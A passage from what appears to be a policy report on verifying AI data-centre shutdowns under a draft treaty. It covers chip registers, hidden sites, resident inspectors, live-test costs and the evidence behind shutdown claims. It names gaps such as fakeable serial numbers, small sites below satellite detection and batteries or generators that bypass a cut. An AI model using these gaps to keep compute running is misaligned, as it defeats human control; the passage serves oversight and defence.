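Inspectors can count chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers do not protect strongly against cheating, and suggest a secret key or another unique physical feature in each chip. Inspectors could also compare the site's power use before the shutdown with what the declared chips should draw. This comparison is difficult where old and new processors, or AI and non-AI computers, share a building.

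Even a perfect count covers only the sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch searched only for large sites, and it could trace many more chips to a company without knowing which building they were in. Satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft treaty would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold of only about 21 kilowatts.

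### Checking that the site stays off

The final part of the test runs for as long as the shutdown is supposed to last. Early on, staff should restore grid power and send ordinary power-on commands to see whether anything restarts. Inspectors can seal the open breakers and leave their meters running. Where other checks cannot rule out forbidden work, the draft treaty would require chips to be powered off and "continually verified" as inactive, by on-site inspectors or another approved method.

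Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Keeping two there would take more than eight people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. That is affordable for a few large sites, and the United States already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Staffing thousands of small data centres this way would be much harder.

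### The cost of live tests

A live test stops useful work. Suppose a site has 100,000 processors, each earning $2 an hour, and needs six hours to recover fully, about as long as Google's London site did. The lost computing would be worth

100,000 × $2 × 6 = $1.2 million.

In a shared building, the test would also interrupt other customers' work. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, and the draft treaty includes a similar rule.

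A full test costs least before the first customers arrive. After that, owners could test one hall at a time during planned maintenance and check the trip circuits more often. A hall-by-hall test would not show whether staff can stop ten halls before the deadline. Owners also need to repeat the full test after major changes, because a new generator or a second power feed could bypass a shutdown that used to work.

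Tests alone can't prove a very low failure rate. If a shutdown works ten times in a row, its true chance of failure could still be about one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.0005 would take about 6,000 successful tests. An owner therefore needs the calculation to estimate the risk from rare hardware faults and the live test to catch design mistakes.

### Claims that need a test

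*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems "relatively technically straightforward" if they are contained to data centres. That may be true of a site that has passed a full test, but few owners have published evidence of passing one. Regulators, customers and insurers should accept each of the following claims only if it comes with the test result.

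| Claim | Result to ask for |
|---|---|
| "We can cut the power from a single point." | One action stops every rack, including racks with their own batteries. |
| "The electricity company can turn the site off." | The processors stop even though the batteries are charged and the generators have fuel. |
| "The shutdown system is SIL 3." | The rating covers the whole function, including the breaker, and a separate analysis covers deliberate attacks. |
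| "The two shutdown channels are independent." | Each channel works with the other disabled, and engineers find no shared program, sensor or power supply. |
| "The stop button works even if the computers are compromised." | The servers stop while a second team uses the site's controls to try to keep them running. |
| "The screens show that everything is off." | An outside meter between the batteries and the racks agrees, and so do people in the hall. |
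| "The servers will stay off." | Nothing restarts after grid power returns and somebody sends power-on commands. |
| "We have accounted for all the chips." | Inspectors match the chips to a register using identifiers that are hard to fake. |
| "We have already tested it." | The record gives the date, the load, the parts that staff skipped and any changes to the site since. |
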